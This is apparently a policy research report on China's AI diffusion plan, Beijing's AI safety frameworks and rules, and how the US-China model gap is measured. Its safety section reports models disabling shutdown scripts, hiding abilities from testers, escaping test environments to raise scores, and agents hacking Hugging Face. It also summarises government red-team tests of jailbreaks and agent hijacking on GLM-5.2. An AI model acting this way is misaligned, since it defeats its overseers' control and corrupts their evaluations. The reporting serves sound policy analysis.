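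Sheehan made the same case in more detail. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because local governments were selling less land. Investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Many investors had also lost money when Beijing cracked down on technology companies, and were reluctant to back its next priority. The state can most easily give orders to state-owned companies, but these often lack the technical staff to use AI well.

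Sheehan also set out the case for the policy. Rich cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen still have money and can find out what works before others copy them. Robot makers are close to the factories that will use their products. AI Plus gives officials permission to experiment, since an official whose AI project fails can now say it served a national priority. It may also make more data available at little cost, if courts allow developers to train on copyrighted work and public bodies release what they own.

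Sheehan leaned toward the pessimistic case and expected most of the policy's effect to come within about two years. Sheehan thought China might still spread AI faster than the United States over five to ten years, but because of a stronger economy, easier-to-use technology and determined entrepreneurs rather than the policy.

The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney is more optimistic because of China's record with long-term plans. It considers Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan, largely successful in electric vehicles, trains and renewable power, with more mixed results in aircraft and chips. But that plan mainly helped companies make new products. AI Plus is meant to change how hospitals, factories and offices work, and subsidies are less useful for that.

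### What has happened since

Investment has recovered. Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan (roughly $37 billion) in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in all of 2025, according to a CNNIC report covered by Global Times. CNNIC's total for 2025 is much higher than the data Sheehan used would suggest, so the two series can't be joined. But CNNIC's counting method alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

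The money may not be going to the companies most important to AI Plus. The average deal was more than twice as large as in 2025, which suggests that a few big companies received much of the money. If CNNIC included DeepSeek's first funding round, that deal made up about a fifth of the total. Robotics companies received 38.2% of Chinese AI venture capital in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. Robots could eventually help factories a great deal, but hospitals need other kinds of start-ups to help them connect models to patient records.

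The forecasts about public money and difficult integration have been more accurate. Government revenue fell in 2025, and the Global Times article on the core AI industry still lists scattered uses and high deployment costs as obstacles to large-scale adoption.

China had built more than 120,000 high-quality datasets by mid-2026, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026), but that count doesn't show whether anyone uses them. The National Data Administration is still working with 106 leading organisations and 140 pilot organisations to find out what training data industry needs, which suggests that supply and demand don't yet match well.

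Singer and Sheehan underestimated how quickly investors would return, but they were right that putting AI to work inside companies would be slow. Companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and other smart devices in the first half of 2026, which could bring China close to the 70% target for devices on some measures.

Arcesati argues that output per worker would be a better test of success than the number of robots installed. In a PwC survey described by the business site BCCCI, 52% of Chinese chief executives said AI had raised their revenue, compared with 29% worldwide. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because executives have reason to sound positive about a national priority. In the survey that @IT describes, which covered about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on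 productivity over three years.

### Jobs and wasteful competition

AI Plus could also cause problems if it succeeds. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption might destroy jobs faster than the state can respond, and that graduates with good technical degrees are especially exposed. Their field may be transformed during the four years they spend on a degree. Youth unemployment already exceeded 17% in 2025.

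Drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's robotaxis, and officials share some of this concern about jobs. One sentence in AI Plus tells officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation toward work that creates jobs. Sheehan thought the sentence significant because Chinese policy experts had until recently ranked unemployment low among AI's risks.

The adoption figures suggest that AI has not yet caused large job losses in manufacturing, and it may never do so. Few factories use large models, and in the four-country survey more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment between 2023 and 2025. Office workers and new graduates may be affected sooner, since AI has spread faster in their kind of work.

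Singer also worries about "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that nobody profits. When every province receives the same instruction, many back the same industries. Local governments have already built too many data centres, and companies now offer more than 400 models of humanoid robot. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has warned of a robotics bubble. Sheehan would accept some of this waste. Many individual projects that followed the 2017 AI plan were useless, but the campaign still left China with more start-ups and researchers.

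### Chinese models abroad

Chinese open-weight models have spread widely in other countries. By July 2026 users worldwide had downloaded them more than 10 billion times, according to industry ministry figures (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*). In September CNNIC reported that the top six models on a major global usage ranking were all Chinese (Yicai Global, *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%*). But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together earn only about 7% as much as Anthropic.

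These facts are compatible because downloads are a reasonable sign of interest among developers but a bad measure of use. A company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, and a student may download it and never open it, while one copy on a busy server can answer millions of questions.

Usage rankings normally count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts track real work more closely, but the rankings usually cover only services where developers choose among many companies' models. They leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run an open model on their own machines. A coding agent that rereads a long program at every step can also use more tokens in an hour than a person chatting uses in a month.

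Revenue depends on price as well as use. DeepSeek's V3.2 model costs about 25 times less to run at large scale than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to China Innovation Watch. If their prices differed by the same ratio, DeepSeek would have to process 25 times as many tokens to earn the same amount. It earns nothing when a foreign company downloads the model and runs it independently.

DeepSeek is most popular where it has little American competition. MPost's *Microsoft Highlights Growing AI Divide* (2026) reports that its usage is highest in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. OpenAI does not offer its services in any of these countries. DeepSeek's usage is also growing in Africa, helped by its free chatbot and partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* treats this as part of a contest between the United States and China to get other countries to adopt their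 models. China is doing well in that contest, but free users in poorer countries bring in little money for training the next model.

### Do diffusion and frontier work compete?

Applications and model development mostly support each other financially. Z.ai earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay to use its models, and investors value the labs partly because they expect more such customers. There is little sign that applications are taking money away from model development. China's AI industry grew by 40% in 2025, to 1.2 trillion yuan, according to *China's AI industry scale exceeds $167 billion in 2025, up 40%* (Tang, 2026). Applications made up 55% of the total but grew by only 22%, while the segment covering models and their software frameworks grew by 189%, from a small base.

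Advanced chips involve a harder trade-off because a lab can't use the same chips to train a new model and answer customers at the same time, as Moonshot found after releasing Kimi K3. Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the main limit on China's computing power, so a popular product leaves a lab with less capacity for its next training run unless it can rent more elsewhere.

But much of the diffusion Beijing wants doesn't need those chips. A fan controller or a phone assistant can run on modest hardware, and about 29% of China's data-centre rack space was empty in June 2026. Arcesati describes an emerging division in which companies use foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and other domestic makers gain the rest of the market. Widespread use of AI then gives Chinese chipmakers customers and experience, which could help the labs later.

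That division may not last. In 2026 China opened its first cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with domestic technology, according to Wang. A cluster of that size could serve many businesses or, if the chips work together reliably enough, train a very large model. As domestic chips improve, officials and companies will have to choose more often between serving businesses and training large models.

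## How does Beijing treat the dangers of advanced AI?

Chinese officials say openly that powerful AI could escape human control, and their warnings have become more specific each year. But the rules that bind developers mostly concern the content chatbots produce for the public, and do not appear to require tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. The warnings bear on whether Beijing expects AI to surpass people soon, because a government that did would have good reason to prepare for losing control of it.

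### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In the first version, the committee could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

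The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence. It also introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. In a commentary on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" and wrote that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security, according to China Daily.

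*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the 2025 version also covered the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts from universities, research labs and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write that version, so it is a good guide to what Chinese specialists think, but a weaker guide to the Politburo's views.

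TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that development exceed their control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and into real systems to get better scores. The last of these resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so TC260 seems to have learned some of this from American companies' disclosures.

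The same document calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. The risks it lists range from false answers and biased data to robots that injure people. They also include American-style export controls, which could cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews adds that later parts cover threats to ideology and cultural diversity. Because the list is so broad, a risk's inclusion is little indication of how much it worries the leadership.

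"Loss of control" is also a loose term, with no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The glossary distinguishes between a system ceasing to follow rules or instructions and people losing the ability to manage it. An office agent that deletes the wrong files is an example of the first, and a program that copies itself faster than anyone can shut it down is an example of the second. TC260's principle covers both, since it begins with misbehaving agents and ends by calling for AI to remain under human control at all times.

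### Xi Jinping and the security minister

Xi Jinping used this language himself in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," according to Mint (2026). He also asked officials to watch the "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks of AI, which are two of the framework's three categories. The speech was his most extensive statement on AI so far, according to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026).

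Xi then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a veiled criticism of American chip controls. His main phrase resembled an earlier statement by the industry minister, Li Lecheng, who said in March that AI must "remain under the control of people", according to AI Safety in China.

Translation adds some uncertainty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials have long paired it with *kekong*, or "controllable", which in technology policy can also mean that a computer system does not depend on foreign suppliers. Xi's sentence is clearer than most because it specifies control by humans, so it is fair evidence that the leadership accepts the problem as real. It doesn't show how likely or how near Xi thinks the problem is.

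Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described different dangers in an article on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 published its new framework. Chen called AI the main battleground of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between great powers, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The article lists six risks:

- threats to political security, such as rumours spread with deepfakes;
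- more powerful cyberattacks;
- spying and leaks of secrets;
- foreign monopolies over AI technology;
- disruption to the way the state governs society;
- changes in warfare.

AI escaping human control is not one of the six. Chen worries mainly about who uses AI, and names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks. The article proposes a platform for monitoring AI risks and regular safety guidance for companies and government departments, but does not propose slowing development.

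Chen's omission is weak evidence that leaders dismiss the risk of rogue AI, because a minister responsible for catching spies would naturally write about foreign enemies. The article is better evidence of how one powerful ministry connects danger with competition. If American models can find weaknesses in Chinese power grids and banks, China has reason to build both better defences and equally strong models. According to Mint, Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it.

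### What developers must do before release

The frameworks are not law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators can use it to judge companies. A company might therefore follow it to avoid trouble with regulators.

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company normally has to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) explained how to do the assessment. Developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers.

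TC260 also told companies in that document to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its possible use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. But none of these was among the 31 risks that companies had to test for. The 2023 measures don't cover models that companies haven't offered to the Chinese public. A lab can therefore use a powerful model for its own research without passing the assessment, although a self-improving system would probably appear inside a lab first.

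Two Chinese specialists confirm a gap in safety testing. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, has said that the rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhang said the system depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

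The government is doing more about AI agents, which can act as well as talk. In a May 2026 document, the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. They want developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's harmful actions, and users to keep the final say over decisions. According to the *Economic Daily*, the document is titled "implementation opinions", a form Chinese agencies use to set policy and that usually needs more detailed rules to enforce it.

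China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI. If the final standard requires companies to test whether an agent can escape its controls, it would bring what officials require much closer to what they say. A general AI law seems further away. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August only that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

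The draft export controls of October 2026 come closest to regulating dangerous abilities directly. Colville explains that the proposed ban on exporting AI with strong hacking skills also lists the ability to escape closed test environments and self-replicate. But an export ban would not stop a company from building such a system and using it in China.

Outsiders also learn little when something goes wrong. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, since 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Many labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Z.ai used to publish a list of the software flaws its GLM-5.3 model had found, but removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. Chinese labs' technical papers do describe agents misusing network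 access and crashing internal systems, but none describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. The government may well know of worse incidents that have not been made public.

### What tests have found

CAICT, a state institute, has tested the safety of AI models since 2024. In July 2025 it published results on how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai handle coding. It put one model in its safest category and rated three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

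ChinAI points out that CAICT leaves most of its results anonymous, so customers can't avoid the high-risk models and outsiders can't check whether developers fixed them. In another test, CAICT found that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model tripled when testers tried to provoke it, though the increase could still be small if the starting rate was low.

Some of CAICT's work concerns political and social content. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk". The 2026 tests cover a wider range, including AI phones, automated testing by agents and how independently AI can write code. Companies register for these tests and receive certificates, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

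Foreign governments have published more about specific Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shortly after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model then available and found its safeguards mixed.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. CAISI then gave the model ten longer tasks that required developing working attacks on software flaws, but didn't state a malicious purpose. The model refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

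GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI's own automated system took longer to find a successful attack on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, though the closed American models resisted attack even longer.

These comparisons partly reflect the difference between open and closed models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its online service. Still, anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it in the same form. They can also retrain it to stop refusing, so CAISI regards its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

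The UK AI Security Institute found that users could get around DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed one of the institute's closed test environments. The problems TC260 describes therefore affect Chinese models as well as American ones.

Weak safeguards are sometimes useful. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less helpful. Analysing an attack takes some of the same skills as carrying one out, so a model that refuses every request involving those skills can't help defenders either.

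### China's proposals for the world

Abroad, China presents AI safety as a matter for all countries, in which the United Nations should lead. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Xi Jinping's offers to developing countries included regional cooperation centres and 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to Sinica. Sinocism's *Xi’s India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI* reports that in September he proposed an "Open Source AI for All" initiative at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

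These proposals mostly concern access to AI and a say in its rules. They would help a country that wants cheap models and trained engineers, but none would limit how powerful a model any lab may build. OhmyNews notes that the principles in an appendix to Framework 3.0 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Both would appeal to governments that use Chinese technology and don't want Washington to stop them.

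Some of China's diplomacy addresses catastrophic AI risks. TC260 wants countries to work on common rules for these risks, and in September a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. So far these are general appeals without limits or inspections. Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

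### Shared concern or useful language?

One explanation for the gap between warnings and rules is that Beijing shares the concern but thinks Chinese models are too weak to justify slowing down. Tse says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but describe and rank them differently. Some engineers at leading Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint) that an existential threat seemed distant while they were still months or more behind. In the same article, Qian suggests that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She adds that Chinese researchers lack the American habit of evaluating AI's effects on society.

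The other explanation is that safety language mainly serves political control at home and diplomacy abroad. World Journal reports that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Chen's article shows that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest between adversaries and will not compromise on political security or control of data. ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3* describes Chinese state media calling American safety warnings hypocritical and using the Hugging Face incident to define safety on China's terms. ChinaTalk also reports that some Chinese AI researchers now see American talk of safety as a way to contain China.

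The foreign ministry's statements can support either view. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering" in response to American calls to moderate AI development. A day later he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A government could sincerely fear rogue AI and also suspect its rival's proposals are a trap.

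The political explanation accounts well for Chen's article and for the inclusion of export controls among AI's safety risks, but less well for TC260's account of models that deceive testers and resist shutdown, which censors would have little reason to invent. TC260 probably also wants to impress foreigners, since it publishes the framework in English as well as Chinese. But Chinese specialists have made the warnings more detailed each year, and drafters are now working on binding rules for agents. These specialists are probably sincere, and the leadership probably shares their concern at least partly, though it still ranks below growth, self-reliance and political control.

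If weak models were the main reason for the light rules, the rules should become stricter as the models improve. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had matched Mythos's ability to find security flaws. The mandatory standard for agents will be an early test of this explanation, especially if it covers models that labs use internally before releasing them.

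## How is the gap between Chinese and American models measured?

Analysts measure the gap as a difference in score or a lag in time, and the result depends heavily on the tests they use. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in late April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) puts the model only 2.2 months behind on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

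### Score gap and lag

A score gap is the difference in score between the best American and the best Chinese model on a given date. A lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model matching it.

A hypothetical example shows how the two differ. Suppose models released by American labs first reach a score of 50 on a test on 1 January, 60 on 1 April and 70 on 1 October, while models released by Chinese labs reach 50 on 1 May and 60 on 1 November.

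| Date | What happens | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Chinese release | 60 | 50 | 10 | 4 months |
| 1 June | Nothing | 60 | 50 | 10 | 5 months |
| 1 October | American release | 70 | 50 | 20 | 9 months |
| 31 October | Nothing | 70 | 50 | 20 | 10 months |
| 1 November | Chinese release | 70 | 60 | 10 | 7 months |

From May to the end of October, the best Chinese model is as good as the American model released on 1 January. The lag, measured from that release date, grows from four months to ten, until the next Chinese release cuts it to seven. The American release in October doubles the score gap but doesn't change the lag.

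Counting only the lag at release gives four months and then seven, while measuring the lag on 31 October gives ten. The lag at release is better for judging how quickly Chinese labs repeat an American advance, and the current lag is better for judging what people can use now. Many published figures are lags at release, and they go out of date quickly.

Both of these lags are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated both kinds of lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but on current trends Chinese labs would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release.

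Real scores rarely match as neatly as those in the table, so analysts also have to decide how to date a Chinese model that scores between two American ones. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, which gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to one lucky release, but they can hide a real change of pace.

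When progress speeds up, a country can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to almost twice as many points as it did in the earlier period.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

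CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. It treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the exam questions. Each AI model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks, so nobody has to judge in advance how hard a task is.

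The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model is more capable than another, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds.

For V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
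|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
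| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |
| **All fields** | **Estimated score** | **1260** | **800** |

The scores differ by 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 had about a 61% chance of solving a task where V4 Pro had a 10% chance, about 93% where V4 Pro had 50%, and about 99% where V4 Pro had 90%. The gap in success rates is widest on tasks that are hard for V4 Pro but within reach of GPT-5.5.

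Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, which means 11 to 18 times the odds.

GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on OTIS-AIME-2025, so its odds there are infinite, but no other benchmark shows a fourteenfold difference in overall odds. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, GPT-5.5's overall odds were only about 4.4 times V4 Pro's. One reason is that benchmarks mix tasks of very different difficulty. Both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, so their totals are closer than their results on the tasks in between. Another reason is that a single capability number fits V4 Pro rather badly, since it was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind in cyber.

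CAISI measured the lag in time separately from the 460-point gap in scores. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

### Objections to the government's figure

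One objection is that outsiders cannot check private tests. CAISI wrote PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and has not released it. If its tasks happened to suit American models, DeepSeek could not show it. But secrecy prevents developers from training on the answers. Only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 were non-public, and V4 Pro also did badly on the cyber benchmark, which CAISI lists as public, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks.

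A lab can also understate a rival model's ability by running it badly. To guard against this, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, it used a special prompt from the developer for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

The choice of comparison models is also open to dispute, especially for cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro's running costs with those of one American model, the small GPT-5.4 mini, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It says it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only this one. This choice does not affect the estimate of the lag, because CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models.

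The most obvious objection is that CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and is judging America's main competitor. In 2025 CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks" and warned of dangers to American national security. CAISI's best answer is that it committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it could not drop the ones DeepSeek did well on.

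That rules out picking tests after seeing the results, but the original choice of tests still matters. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, counted as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably have made V4 Pro look closer to the frontier. By July, CAISI no longer tested abstract reasoning, so the lags it found for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are based on somewhat different tests.

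An outside estimate suggests that CAISI's figure may be a little high but not wildly wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Britain is an American ally, so its estimate only partly eases the worry about bias.

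### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and concludes that the performance gap has "effectively closed". The 2.7% figure seems to contradict CAISI's.

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1464. The difference is 39 points, which is 2.7% of 1464.

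The points mean something, but the percentage means very little. Under the standard Elo formula, the higher-rated model's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings.

A 39-point lead means that people would prefer Claude to the Chinese model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The ratings would then be 2503 and 2464, and the American lead would fall to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would rise to 8.4%. Claude would win 56% of the time in both cases.

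A percentage can also make a large lead look small. In May 2023 GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which Stanford HAI expresses as 15.2%. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 would have won about 73% of comparisons between the two. Win rates are more helpful, and Artificial Analysis (2026) uses them to explain its own ratings. In January it reported that Kimi K2.5's rating on a test of office work implied a 66% win rate against the previous best open-weight model.

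CAISI's 460 points can't be compared directly with Arena's 39, even though CAISI also calls its scores Elo and uses 400 points for a tenfold change in odds. CAISI measures the odds that a model solves a task, while Arena measures the odds that it wins a vote against another model. If two models both write a good email, voters will be split even when one of them is much better at finding a flaw in a large program.

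Companies can also adapt their models to Arena. According to Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that developers can test different versions of a model privately, and found that training on Arena data improves results on Arena-style tests. So a high rating may partly reflect a model's ability to please Arena's voters. The ratings are good evidence that people found the two countries' best chatbots about equally pleasant to use in March 2026, but weak evidence of how well the chatbots do difficult work.

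In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. Axios drew a much broader conclusion in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked models to build attacks on 41 real software flaws. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

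### Public and private tests

Once a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train models on similar questions without copying any of them. Both practices raise a model's score more than they improve its general ability. A private benchmark withholds the questions or the answers to prevent this.

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and the company has gradually moved it toward private tests. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, and objects that the company chooses the weights by hand and ignores each test's difficulty.

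Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% to prevent gaming, according to Artificial Analysis. Version 5, released on 28 October, raised it to 60%. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

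Neither model had changed, so the revision shows how much the choice of tests matters. But it doesn't isolate the effect of using private tests, because Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long practical tasks and made some of the scoring stricter. In FrontierCode 2.0, for example, a model has to change a real open-source program, and graders judge whether the program's maintainers would accept the change, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*.

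Results on individual tests confirm that privacy is only part of the explanation. One of the widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not count that test as private. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored almost the same, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat both with 28%.

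The 12-point gap also depends on which Chinese models are included. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when version 5 appeared. Among models whose weights people could already download, the best score was 32, which was 26 points behind Claude. The 12-point gap is the right one for comparing the two countries, because people inside and outside China could use Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service. The larger gap applied to companies that wanted to run a model on their own machines that week.

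Many estimates of China's lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two comparisons can give different results. On Arena in March 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 49 points behind Claude, while ByteDance's closed model was 39 points behind.

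The most direct evidence on public and private tests comes from a comparison of closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of them 4.3 months later.

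They made about 110 such measurements. In 2026, open-weight models were about 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The results were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone.

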